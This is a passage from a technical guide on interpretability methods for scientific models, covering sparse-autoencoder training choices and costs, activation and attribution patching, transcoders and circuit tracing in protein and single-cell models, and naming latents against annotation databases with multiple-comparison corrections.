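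Rare latents stayed active 64.5% of the time with k at 32, 59.1% at 64 and 49.7% at 128. Dictionary size made hardly any difference, with averages between 57.0% and 58.9%. The reconstruction error of the largest dictionary fell by about a third as k rose, so a team that chose k by reconstruction alone would pick 128, the least reliable setting.

Latents drop out because only the k highest-scoring ones are kept. At k = 128, the latent in 128th place drops out if the one in 129th rises slightly above it, even if the 128th's score hasn't changed. The gap between the scores on either side of the cut-off was less than 0.01 in 54% of examples at k = 128, compared with 10% at k = 32. After paraphrasing, latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

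Huang and colleagues then added a term to the loss to keep a text's active latents ranked above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to choose the method, this raised the figure for rare latents in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no decline in reconstruction quality. It did not help Gemma-2-9B, where the figure went from 64.7% to 63.9%. Nearly half the latents in the Gemma experiment were dead, and its scores were less tightly bunched around the cut-off, so the added term had less to fix.

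Two details limit how far this result applies to proteins. "Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, but the average latent in the running example is active on only 0.39% of residues, so most of its latents would fall below that range. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text before comparing it with its paraphrase, and activations on a single residue might behave differently.

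A biologist can run a similar test with related proteins in place of paraphrases. If two close relatives both bind zinc with the same cysteine, a latent for zinc binding should be active on that cysteine in both. Biohub's layer 60 dictionaries cover k from 16 to 512, so a team can compare them on a few thousand aligned pairs before training anything. A team can also replace the TopK rule with fixed thresholds after training, as He and colleagues did. A latent then can't drop out just because others have become stronger, though it can still fall below its own threshold.

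### Lower precision and very large dictionaries

Memory isn't a concern for the running example. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weight, its gradient and Adam's two averages take four bytes each, which gives the 16 bytes per parameter mentioned earlier. For 84 million parameters, that is 1.3 gigabytes. A dictionary with a million latents for Gemma-2-2b has 4.83 billion parameters and needs 77 gigabytes for these four values alone. Each training step also needs memory for the table of latent values, and each copy of that table takes 4 gibibytes at 262,144 latents and 4,096 tokens.

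Chanind-goodfire tests how far lower precision can reduce this by comparing eleven recipes on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, with 32,768 latents and 500 million tokens per run. Chanind-goodfire reports 72 matched SAEs, but eleven recipes on two models with three random seeds make 66. A twelfth recipe would account for the difference.

The recipes performed similarly on average inputs. The main test measured the AUC of simple classifiers trained on the latents for 113 tasks. Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits lowered the AUC by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the spread between runs that differed only in their random seed. On Gemma, a test of whether changing latents has the expected effect also found no clear difference. Storing the averages in 4 bits, however, caused a small but consistent loss on both models.

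The results were very different for unusually large activations. In Gemma, the first token of a text has an activation vector 13.7 times as long as an ordinary token's, and training had excluded first tokens. The table gives each recipe's reconstruction error on them, relative to that of 32-bit training.

| Recipe (Gemma-2-2b) | Relative error | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit multiplications, one scale per matrix | 0.98 | 1 |
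| 16-bit weights, 32-bit averages | 0.99 | 1 |
| 32-bit throughout | 1.00 | 3 |
| 8-bit multiplications, one scale per row | 1.03 | 1 |
| 8-bit multiplications, one scale per row, precise gradients | 1.05 | 1 |
| 16-bit weights, 16-bit averages | 1.22 | 1 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer averages, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 3 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer averages | 23.46 | 3 |
| 16-bit weights, 4-bit integer averages | 24.41 | 3 |
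| 8-bit multiplications per row, 8-bit integer averages | 30.91 | 3 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit floating-point averages | 65.68 | 3 |

Using low precision for the weights and multiplications does little harm, but storing Adam's running averages in 8 bits causes problems. Stochastic rounding fixes most of them. Suppose the format can store 10 or 11 but nothing between, and each step should add 0.1 to a value of 10. Ordinary rounding returns the value to 10 every time. Stochastic rounding raises it to 11 one time in ten, which gives the right change on average. At a million latents, stochastic rounding added 1.6% to the time per step and needed no extra memory.

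The 23-fold error comes from tokens the autoencoder never saw, so it doesn't show that 8-bit training harms rare features that are in the training data. But a protein with unusually large activations might have similarly large errors, and an average score wouldn't reveal them. The problem also occurs with 32-bit training, where the error on start tokens was 2.8 times the error on ordinary tokens at 32,768 latents and 17.3 times at 131,072. Anyone who leaves ESMC's start and end tokens out of training should also leave them out of the analysis.

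JumpReLU failed in another way. The target was 100 active latents, but with otherwise identical settings, training ended with 17 in 32-bit, 70 with 8-bit averages, and 86 with 8-bit averages and stochastic rounding. Rounding had erased most of the small updates to the thresholds. Keeping only the thresholds' averages in full precision largely fixed this in a shorter test with one seed. None of this showed in the training loss, so a team using JumpReLU should count the active latents during every run.

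The savings in memory and time are substantial for large dictionaries. The next table gives the hours needed for 500 million tokens, or 122,070 steps, based on the measured seconds per step on one H100. In a recomputed step, the program processes the latents in blocks and calculates some values twice to avoid storing them.

| Latents | Adam's averages | Step | Peak memory (GiB) | Seconds per step | H100-hours |
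|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 32-bit | Ordinary | 49.57 | 0.1787 | 6.1 |
| 262,144 | 8-bit | Ordinary | 22.46 | 0.1269 | 4.3 |
| 524,288 | 8-bit | Ordinary | 44.63 | 0.2552 | 8.7 |
| 524,288 | 8-bit | Recomputed | 22.93 | 0.3537 | 12.0 |
| 786,432 | 8-bit | Ordinary | 66.80 | 0.3842 | 13.0 |
| 786,432 | 8-bit | Recomputed | 34.23 | 0.5051 | 17.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 8-bit, stochastic rounding | Recomputed | 45.54 | 0.8146 | 27.6 |
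| 1,048,576 | 16-bit | Recomputed | 54.38 | 0.8014 | 27.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 4-bit | Recomputed | 77.25 | 0.9868 | 33.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 32-bit | Recomputed | Does not fit | – | – |

Four-bit averages need the most memory because the software expands both of them to 32 bits during each update. An earlier bug had hidden the savings completely by making all eleven recipes run out of memory at the same size. A few small quantities were kept in 32 bits for safety, and whenever the program combined them with the largest table, it converted that table to 32 bits too.

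Chanind-goodfire recommends 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages with stochastic rounding. The measurements suggest that most teams could use 16-bit averages instead, which is simpler. Even at a million latents, 16-bit averages need only 9 gibibytes more memory and take no longer. They also had a smaller error on the large activations, though that result comes from a single run. Eight-bit averages make sense when the job won't fit in memory without saving those 9 gibibytes.

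The run with 1,048,576 latents also kept Gemma-2-2b on the same H100, and memory use peaked at 56.5 gibibytes. It lasted 200 steps, less than three minutes, and nobody measured the quality of the result. A full run on 500 million tokens would take a little over a day and cost about $80, plus roughly an hour to run Gemma. A protein laboratory could afford that, but one person working full time would need more than 40 years to name a million latents at five minutes each.

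### One dictionary or a full suite

SAEs are far less expensive for one laboratory than published suites can make them look. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, both from 2024, are now mostly of historical interest, but their scale helps explain why SAEs have a reputation for being expensive. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), the project used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. It produced more than 400 dictionaries, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

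Lieberum and colleagues report that training the Gemma Scope autoencoders took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a fifth of its training compute is roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 44,000 H100-hours. The running example needs about 3.5 hours, including the time to run ESMC.

He et al. trained 256 SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions within a layer and two dictionary sizes. Together the SAEs have about 170 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) trained over a trillion parameters to cover every layer of five models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At the monthly rate of $25 per terabyte assumed earlier, storing Gemma Scope 2's 110 petabytes of data would cost $2.75 million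 a month.

At the prices assumed here, generating activations again is cheaper than storing them. Eight billion activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 110 terabytes, which would cost $2,750 a month to store, while generating them again would take at most 100 H100-hours, or $300. Google's costs are evidently different, because Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. A laboratory should do this calculation with its own prices.

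A team needs a suite of autoencoders to compare layers or trace a circuit through them, and even a suite is affordable for a scientific model. The table gives the estimated cost of training Biohub's dictionaries for ESMC 6B at the ideal speed, assuming each one used the 8 billion tokens mentioned in Yoo's slides.

| Job | Dictionaries | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Running ESMC 6B once | – | 71 |
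| Hidden states, 16,384 latents | 80 | 224 |
| MLP outputs, 131,072 latents | 80 | 1,790 |
| Layer 60, varied settings | 30 | 260 |
| Total | 190 | 2,345 |

That is about $7,000, though code that runs slower in practice might double it. Training accounts for 97% of the compute here, the reverse of the running example, because a single pass through the model supplies activations for all 190 dictionaries.

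### How many runs to budget for

Published GPU-hour totals for scientific models are hard to find. The study of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 reports a sample of 10 million proteins and 2.5 billion residues, but not the GPU-hours. The sample size is enough to estimate them, and the same method works for Evo 2 and ESMC. Each row below is an estimate for one dictionary at the ideal speed.

| Dictionary | Training tokens | Hours to run the model | Hours to train the SAE |
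|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 3B, layer 36, 20,480 latents | 2.5 billion | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| Evo 2 7B, layer 26, 32,768 latents | 1 billion | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| ESMC 6B, layer 60, 16,384 latents | 8 billion (second-hand) | 53 | 2.8 |

The largest of these costs less than $170, but one run is never the whole bill. Gemma Scope's 400 or so dictionaries come in several levels of sparsity, and the full release has more than 2,000 sets of weights. Simon and Zou trained 120 autoencoders to publish six for their smallest model. The number of runs grows quickly because the choices multiply:

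runs = layers × values of k × dictionary sizes × learning rates × seeds

Testing every combination of three values of each setting would take 243 runs. The learning rate is worth varying because it ranges from 0.00007 to 0.0008 in the text projects above. Seeds are also worth varying because two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn different features. But a team doesn't need to test every combination. It can fix the layer, find a learning rate that works, then vary k, and repeat only the final choice with other seeds.

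For the running example, a reasonable plan is to try four values of k with three learning rates each, then train the best setting with three more seeds. That makes 15 runs, or 20 if we allow for five failures. At Goodfire's measured speed, the 20 runs would take about 6 H100-hours and cost $18, provided the team has stored its activations. Passing all 500 million residues through ESMC again for every run would add 66 H100-hours, or $198.

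The code for this stage needs little work. SAELens and NVIDIA's package already contain trainable autoencoders, and the ESM-2 3B project used one from dictionary_learning, an open library written for text models. A fair estimate of staff time is three days: one to connect the training code to the activations and test it on a small dictionary, one to run and compare the settings, and one to deal with dead latents and failed runs. That comes to $2,400, more than a hundred times the cost of the GPU time.

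## Tracing what causes an output

Suppose a latent at layer 60 of ESMC 6B is active on every cysteine in a zinc-binding site. The model might use this latent to predict cysteines, or the latent might be a by-product of something else that drives the prediction. The team has to intervene on the latent to find out which.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part of the model and measures the effect on the output. To ablate one SAE latent, a hook replaces the activation h with:

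h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

Here zᵢ is the latent's value and dᵢ is its direction. The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An easy mistake is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction without the latent. This also removes the reconstruction error, so the output can change even if the latent has no effect on it.

Most latents are inactive most of the time, so zero is a normal value for them, but an MLP or an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) does not normally output zero. Setting a whole head to zero can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, and the prediction may become much worse for that reason alone. Researchers therefore often substitute the head's average output or use activation patching.

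Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. It needs two inputs that differ in the thing under study. For a zinc site with four cysteines, the team could mask one cysteine, then make an altered version in which serines replace the other three. The procedure is:

1. Run the original protein, save its activations and record the log-probability of cysteine at the masked position.
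2. Run the altered protein and record the same number.
3. Run the altered protein again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the difference the patch restored.

restored = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

If the log-probability is −0.2 in the original protein, −2.2 in the altered one and −0.7 after the patch, the patch restored 1.5 of the 2.0 lost, or 75%.

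Copying an activation from the original run into the altered run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the prediction, while copying from the altered run into the original tests whether the model needs it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two attention heads carry the same information, restoring either one may bring the prediction back, but removing only one does no damage.

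For a 500-residue protein, ESMC 6B has 80 × 500 = 40,000 combinations of layer and position, and patching each one takes one forward pass. At the assumed speed of 16 milliseconds per pass, the full map takes 10.6 GPU-minutes and costs about 50 cents per pair. These figures are calculated, not measured. A single protein of that length won't fully use an H100, so a script that runs one patch at a time could be several times slower. Skipping the layers before the patch could make the script twice as fast as the estimate. A coarser map, which patches each of the 3,200 attention heads and 80 MLPs at all positions together, takes less than a minute.

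One pair may be a fluke, however, and 500 pairs would take 88 H100-hours, or $265.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all 40,000 results at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each activation:

estimated effect = (h_original − h_altered) · gradient at h_altered

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, equivalent to at most four forward passes, or 64 milliseconds. All 500 pairs would take about half a minute. The team can use the same gradient to rank SAE latents by multiplying each latent's value by the gradient along its direction. About 32,000 latents are active at layer 60 on a 500-residue protein (64 for each residue), and ablating them one by one, rerunning the last 20 layers each time, would take about two minutes.

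The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the output changes linearly between the two runs. Suppose the output rises with some quantity x until x reaches 1 and then stays level. If x is 0 in the altered run and 3 in the original, the slope at 0 is 1 and the estimated effect is 3, but the true effect is 1. If the slope is taken at 3 instead, it is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. Errors are therefore most likely where the two runs differ a lot, or where the change passes through a function that levels off, such as the one that turns attention scores into proportions.

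Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two runs. In the example, the average slope is one third, and 3 × 1/3 gives the right answer. Using ten points takes ten times as long, which is still under a second per pair. A sensible plan is to rank all sites with integrated gradients, then actually patch the top 200 for each of the 500 pairs. The patching takes 100,000 passes, or 26 minutes.

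### Matched pairs and outputs in science

GPU time is therefore a minor obstacle, and finding a good pair of inputs is harder. Two protein sequences should be the same length, because an insertion shifts every later residue, so position 200 in one run no longer corresponds to position 200 in the other. The change between them should also remove the information under study and disturb as little else as possible.

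In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) met both conditions in a study of repeats, segments that occur twice in the same protein. They masked one residue in one copy. In the other copy, they replaced every residue with its closest match in BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily amino acids replace one another in evolution. The altered copy kept much of its chemistry but no longer contained the answer. Random replacements would also have removed the answer, but they could have affected every part of the model that responds to implausible sequences, making those parts look like components of the mechanism.

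Fluids are harder because turbulent flows soon diverge everywhere, even when two simulations share a grid and a starting state and differ only in viscosity. A patch then carries over a different flow as well as the effect of viscosity. Comparing the simulations after only a few time steps helps. A team could also remove one vortex from the starting state, as long as the edited field still obeys the physics. In an incompressible fluid, as much must flow into each cell as out of it, and crude cutting and pasting violates this at the edges of the edit.

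The team also has to choose an output, which must be a single number. For gradient methods, it must also vary smoothly. The log-probability of a masked residue is the simplest choice. For the zinc site, the log-probability of cysteine minus that of serine would be more specific, because changes that affect both equally cancel out. For a fluid, the total enstrophy in one region is a reasonable choice.

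Many questions in biology don't correspond to anything a model outputs. ESM-2, for example, predicts amino acids, not protein families. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the last MLP's output and traced the classifier's prediction. They argue that classification tasks suit ESM-2 better than amino-acid prediction, since biologists mostly use the model to represent whole proteins. However, the resulting circuit partly explains the classifier, which may rely on information that ESM-2 itself hardly uses.

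### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching finds the layers and positions that affect a model's output but doesn't describe what passes between them. Researchers use transcoders for that, which work like SAEs except that they predict an MLP's output from its input.

A transcoder latent at layer 10 adds a direction to the residual stream, and one at layer 30 reads along another direction. *DifFRACT* (2026) explains that the direct link between them through MLPs alone is the product of those two vectors and is the same for every input. Attention complicates this by moving information between positions differently for each input. Researchers therefore record the attention patterns for one input and hold them fixed. McDougall and colleagues note that this makes the direct links between latents linear. This doesn't work with SAEs, because the model's original nonlinear MLPs still lie between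 one SAE and the next.

An attribution graph is a map of these links for one input and one output. A program builds it as follows:

1. It runs the model and saves the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers.
2. It replaces each MLP with its transcoder. The part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses goes into the graph as a separate error node, a step that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.
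3. Starting from the output, it runs a backward pass to find how strongly each earlier latent affects the target. The link's strength is the source latent's value times the change in the target per unit of the source. A latent with a value of 2 and a slope of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
4. It repeats this for the most influential latents, adds up each latent's influence along all paths to the output, and removes the weakest latents and links.

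Without pruning, the result is too large to read. With 64 active latents per residue in each of 80 layers, a 500-residue protein has 2.56 million active latents and over 3 trillion possible links between them. Tracing back from the top 1,000 latents takes 1,000 backward passes, or about half a minute.

A team should check how much of the influence comes from error nodes, because that part remains unexplained. Because attention is held fixed, the graph also shows that information moved from residue 40 to residue 210 but not why the model connected them, which may be what a structural biologist wants to know.

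Reading the links between latents straight from the weights is simpler because it needs no input, but interference can make the results misleading, since two latents can have a strong link in the weights and never be active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a correction that gives more weight to links between latents that are often active at the same time.

### Cross-layer transcoders

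A concept can be spread over the MLPs of several layers, and separate transcoders then show it as a chain of near-duplicates. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

predicted MLP output at layer n = b + sum over all layers m ≤ n of D(m→n) z(m)

Here z(m) holds the latents of layer m, and D(m→n) is the decoder from layer m to layer n. With L layers, this takes L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders. For ESMC 6B, that is 80 encoders and 3,240 decoders, each with 2,560 × 16,384 weights. The formula gives 27.6 million parameters for Tsui and Talreja's transcoder on the smallest ESM-2, close to the figure of about 28 million that they report. The estimates below use the same assumptions as before.

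| ESMC 6B, 16,384 latents per layer | Layer by layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 139 billion |
| Memory at 16 bytes per parameter | 107 GB | 2.2 TB |
| H100-hours for 500 million residues, with every multiplication | 14 | 290 |

McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern for cross-layer transcoders on Google's Gemma 3 models. The transcoders' parameter count and the compute for a naive implementation both grow with the square of the number of layers. Code that skips inactive latents makes compute grow roughly linearly, but it doesn't reduce the parameter count, so they had to split the decoders across many devices. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

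For ESMC 6B, even 290 H100-hours would cost only $870. The difficulty is memory, because the weights and optimiser alone would fill 28 H100s and somebody would have to write code to train across all of them. Covering four layers instead of 80 would need only 14 weight tables with 587 million parameters in total, which fit easily on one GPU. McDougall and colleagues did something similar on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, using crosscoders, a related design that reconstructs the activations of several layers together.

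The full version may not be worth the trouble. The post *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* argues that the training loss rewards shortcuts. If a model computes A, uses A to compute B, and uses B to compute its answer, a cross-layer transcoder may skip B and compute the answer directly from A, because that takes fewer active latents. In the post's example, the reconstruction is perfect but the circuit is wrong. A team therefore has to test the steps by patching the original model, even when the reconstruction score is good.

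Even ordinary transcoders may be unnecessary for some questions. According to the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, a team could partly trace what causes an output by ranking the MLP's own neurons, which requires no training.

### Circuit-tracing software

The best-known open program for building attribution graphs is circuit-tracer. Its first release, in 2025, supported two text models, Google's Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.2 1B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a newer library that both trains cross-layer transcoders and builds the graphs.

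Such programs need a transcoder for every MLP they replace, and Biohub's ESMC release includes only SAEs. Someone also has to adapt the graph code to each new architecture. *DifFRACT* did this for FLUX.1, an image generator, using transcoders that account for the current generation step. Evo 2's convolution layers would need separate handling.

Protein researchers have a closer starting point in Tsui and Talreja's ProtoMech, which has public code and a website for browsing circuits in the 8-million-parameter ESM-2. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up, ProGenMech, that extends the code and website to the 112-million-parameter ProGen3, a model that generates new protein sequences.

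### Circuits in protein models

Pomerants and colleagues give the clearest account of a mechanism in mid-sized protein models. They tested ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESMC (600 million) on random sequences with a planted repeat, natural proteins with two identical copies of a segment, and natural proteins whose copies differed at up to half their positions. Both models filled in the masked residue correctly at least 99% of the time for identical copies and about 79% for approximate ones.

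For each task, they ranked attention heads and MLPs by attribution patching with integrated gradients on 500 pairs. They then kept only the top-ranked components, replaced the values of all the others with those from the altered run, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In ESM-3, preserving 85% of the performance took about 14% of the components for identical repeats and about 17% for approximate repeats. The circuit for approximate repeats also worked on identical ones, but the circuit for identical repeats only partly worked on approximate ones.

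The circuit for approximate repeats consistently included 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads. Of these, 99 attended to positions a fixed distance away in the sequence, and 43 favoured particular amino acids. The other seven attended to the matching position in the other copy of the repeat, as similar heads do in text models. The circuit also included nearly every MLP, but about 3% of the neurons in each were enough to preserve most of the circuit's performance.

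This is good evidence because the circuit passed an intervention test on many proteins. But the analysis covers only examples that the models got right. Repeats are also unusually convenient to study because the right answer appears elsewhere in the sequence. There is no equally clean way to alter the input for a question such as "why does the model favour this fold?"

The compute was probably tiny. The performance tests come to 150,000 forward passes, based on three tasks, five repetitions, 500 examples and an assumed 20 circuit sizes. ESM-3 would need seven minutes at the ideal speed to run that many 400-residue proteins. ESMC 6B would need about 40 minutes for the same number of 500-residue proteins.

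ProtoMech and ProGenMech replace all the MLPs with transcoders and measure how well the model still works. Both trained their transcoders on 5 million proteins. The table's last column shows results with only the most important latents of the cross-layer transcoders.

| Test | Original | Cross-layer | Layer by layer | Small circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 8M: protein family (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.73 (150 latents) |
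| ESM-2 8M: effects of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 (167 latents) |
| ProGen3: generated sequences (loss, lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 2.54 (719 latents) |
| ProGen3: effects of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 (256 latents) |

The cross-layer version did much better on protein families and only slightly better elsewhere. Its loss was 2.50, compared with 2.00 for the original model, which means that its typical probability per residue was about 60% of the original's. The layer-by-layer version reached 57%, so the extra decoders helped only slightly on this measure.

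All these scores are also somewhat inflated, because both projects kept the original model's attention outputs. Those outputs contain results that the original MLPs computed in earlier layers, so some information bypasses the transcoders. When the transcoders had to supply the input to attention too, performance dropped substantially.

Tsui and colleagues also found that small circuits sometimes outperformed ESM-2. On families where ESM-2 scored below 0.5, the circuits averaged 0.43 and ESM-2 averaged 0.39. They suggest that the circuits filter out noise. But choosing families because ESM-2 scored badly on them biases the comparison towards any alternative whose errors are partly independent of ESM-2's, and this bias may explain the gap.

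The results on designing proteins conflict. In ProtoMech, turning up a circuit's latents produced variants that a neural network trained on laboratory measurements scored higher than those from the other methods in 71% of comparisons. In ProGenMech, Tsui and colleagues found that the same general approach had no detectable effect on ProGen3, and the generated stretches were too repetitive to pass their quality filter. ProGen3 sends each residue through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and the transcoder imitates only their combined output, so the circuits don't show how the model chooses among them.

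*Two Stages of Folding* (2026) applies patching to ESMFold, which predicts protein structures from ESM-2's activations. The paper describes copying activations from a donor protein with a hairpin (two neighbouring strands joined by a tight turn) into a protein without one. Patching all 48 blocks of the folding trunk, the part between the language model and the final structure, produced a hairpin in about 40% of cases. Patching the language model rarely did, and pasting in the donor's amino acids worked less often than patching the trunk. This indicates that the trunk determines whether a hairpin forms, but patching 48 blocks at once replaces most of the trunk's computation with the donor's and doesn't explain how that computation works.

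*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) ablates individual SAE features in the trunk and reads their predicted partners in later blocks. The predicted distances between residues shifted 1.81 times as much as in a matched control. The effect is real but moderate, since ablating unrelated features evidently also changes the structure quite a lot.

### Circuits in cell models

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only SAEs. It ablates one latent at a time in Geneformer or scGPT and records the changes in every latent at later layers. The experiments used 80,191 forward passes, or about eight GPU-minutes at 6 milliseconds per cell, and found 96,892 significant links. The study's main term, "inhibitory", describes a link where removing the source lowers the target, whereas most biologists would say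 that such a source activates the target.

That study traced only 30 latents per layer, chosen from those with the best biological annotations. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced all 4,065 active latents at one layer of Geneformer, which removed this selection bias. Of the 20 most connected latents, eight matched no known annotation. A team that names its latents first and traces only the named ones could therefore miss those most important to the model's computation. Ranking latents by their effect on the output before naming them avoids this problem and saves time on naming.

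It is also easy to mistake a circuit in a cell model for a biological circuit in the cell itself. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) concludes that Geneformer and scGPT represent which genes are active together but little about which genes control which. It measured the specificity of latents' responses to changes in a gene at only 6.2%. A link between two latents may therefore reflect only that some genes tend to rise and fall together.

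### What to reuse, adapt and build

The table gives planning estimates for ESMC 6B. The staff times are guesses based on the tasks above, and the GPU times assume ideal speed.

| Method | Working days | H100-hours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation and patching, ranked by gradients | 5 | 1 | Reuse the hooks, build the pairs |
| Links between latents in Biohub's SAEs | 5 | 4 | Adapt |
| Layer-by-layer transcoders and graphs | 15 | 25 per training run | Adapt the code, train the dictionaries |
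| Cross-layer transcoder on all 80 layers | 40 or more | Up to 290 per training run | Build |

The first row fits the running example. Its five days include two for designing and checking pairs, one for the patching code, and two for running the experiments and reading the results. Those days cost $4,000, and $30 of GPU time would be ample even if the code were slow. The second row assumes that the team ablates each of the 16,384 latents at one layer on 50 proteins.

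Ablation and patching are mature enough for any laboratory that can attach hooks to its model. Layer-by-layer transcoders are a reasonable choice for studying how a model reaches a prediction, and a team can train 20 at a time on one H100. Building a cross-layer transcoder for a 6-billion-parameter protein model is still a research project in itself. The published cross-layer transcoders for proteins cover models with 8 million and 112 million parameters, and their advantage over layer-by-layer transcoders was mostly small.

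## Naming features with databases and language models

By this stage the team has latents that affect the model's output, but knows them only by number. In a text model, a person can often name a latent by reading twenty sentences that activate it. Twenty stretches of amino acids are much harder to interpret. A specialist might recognise GPTGVGKT as a loop that holds phosphate in many ATP-binding proteins, but few patterns are that well known. Some latents also respond to residues that are far apart in the sequence but close together in the folded protein. A patch of a pressure field is even harder to interpret. Researchers therefore use outside information to name latents in scientific models, either by matching the latents to databases or by giving a language model examples with their database entries.

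### Matching latents to annotations

Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, whose entries mark which residues form a binding site, a zinc finger and so on. Their procedure for ESM-2 is a good template:

1. Take 50,000 proteins and convert each annotation into a yes or no for every residue.
2. Run the model and the dictionary, scale each latent so that its maximum is 1, and call it active above a cut-off. They tried five cut-offs, from 0 to 0.8.
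3. Compare every latent with every concept and calculate the scores below.
4. Keep the best cut-off for each pair, and label the latent if its F1 exceeds 0.5 on two separate halves of the proteins.

precision = active residues inside the concept / all active residues

recall = annotated domains with an active residue / all annotated domains

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent is active on 100 residues, 80 of them in zinc fingers, and is active in 30 of the 50 annotated zinc fingers. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.69.

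Counting recall by domain matters because latents are often narrower than annotations. One of Simon and Zou's latents was active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. Its recall was 0.011 when counted by residue and 1 when counted by domain.

This makes high recall easy to achieve, though. A latent active on a random 0.39% of residues, the average in the running example, would hit 69% of 300-residue domains. Low precision normally prevents a false label, since a random latent's precision is only the share of residues the concept covers. But when recall is close to 1, any precision above one third gives an F1 above 0.5. A team should drop concepts that cover more than a third of all residues, or compare each F1 with the value expected by chance.

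Simon and Zou matched 143 of 433 concepts, but only 15 when they used the model's own neurons. The 2,548 labelled latents in the best layer were a quarter of its dictionary, but Simon and Zou put the share across layers below 20%. Some of the labels are too specific. Three latents received the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to those receptors, and the other two responded to beta barrels in general.

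Many labels are names of protein families. *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025), from the InterProt project, reports that many ESM-2 latents are highly active only on particular families. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that takes ESMC's output as input, with a dictionary of the same size and sparsity as the running example. Swiss-Prot annotations provided labels for 13.7% of that dictionary's active latents, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled latents detected a family or domain from a few residues. Such a latent may help classify a protein, but its name doesn't explain what those residues do.

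Protein structure provides annotations that don't depend on a curator. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) labels ESM-2 latents residue by residue with local geometry. Simon and Zou used a simpler test. They found the residue where a latent was most active, averaged the latent's activation over all residues within 6 ångströms of it in the folded protein, and compared that average with the result for shuffled activations. A higher average than the shuffled one means that the latent's activation clusters in the folded protein, even if nobody has named the site.

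Cell models need another method because their tokens are genes. AIDO blog's *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026) describes listing the genes on which each latent is most active, then checking whether genes with a known function are over-represented. The length of the list comes from the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ F²)² / Σ F⁴

F is the latent's average activation on each gene. PR is 12 if a latent is equally active on 12 genes and inactive on the rest, and close to 1 if one gene dominates. The dictionary was trained on blood cells, so a latent's genes are best compared with the genes that blood cells express. Compared with the whole genome, almost any list from blood would seem rich in immune genes.

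For fluids and maps, a team can often calculate the annotation, as Rosenfeld and Sonnewald did with enstrophy, instead of relying on a database that may have gaps. But there can be too much data to score in full. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the test set had about 400 million pixels, and scoring every dictionary on all of them would have taken more compute than training. A sample is enough if the team draws it as widely as the training data.

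### Correcting for 6.6 million comparisons

Testing 16,384 latents against 400 concepts requires 6,553,600 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 328,000 matches, or 20 per latent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests:

0.05 / 6,553,600 = 7.6 × 10⁻⁹

With five cut-offs for each pair, the level falls to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. This keeps the chance of even one false match below 5%, which is stricter than most projects need. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead aims to keep false matches to about 5% of those accepted. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

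p at rank i ≤ 0.05 × i / number of tests

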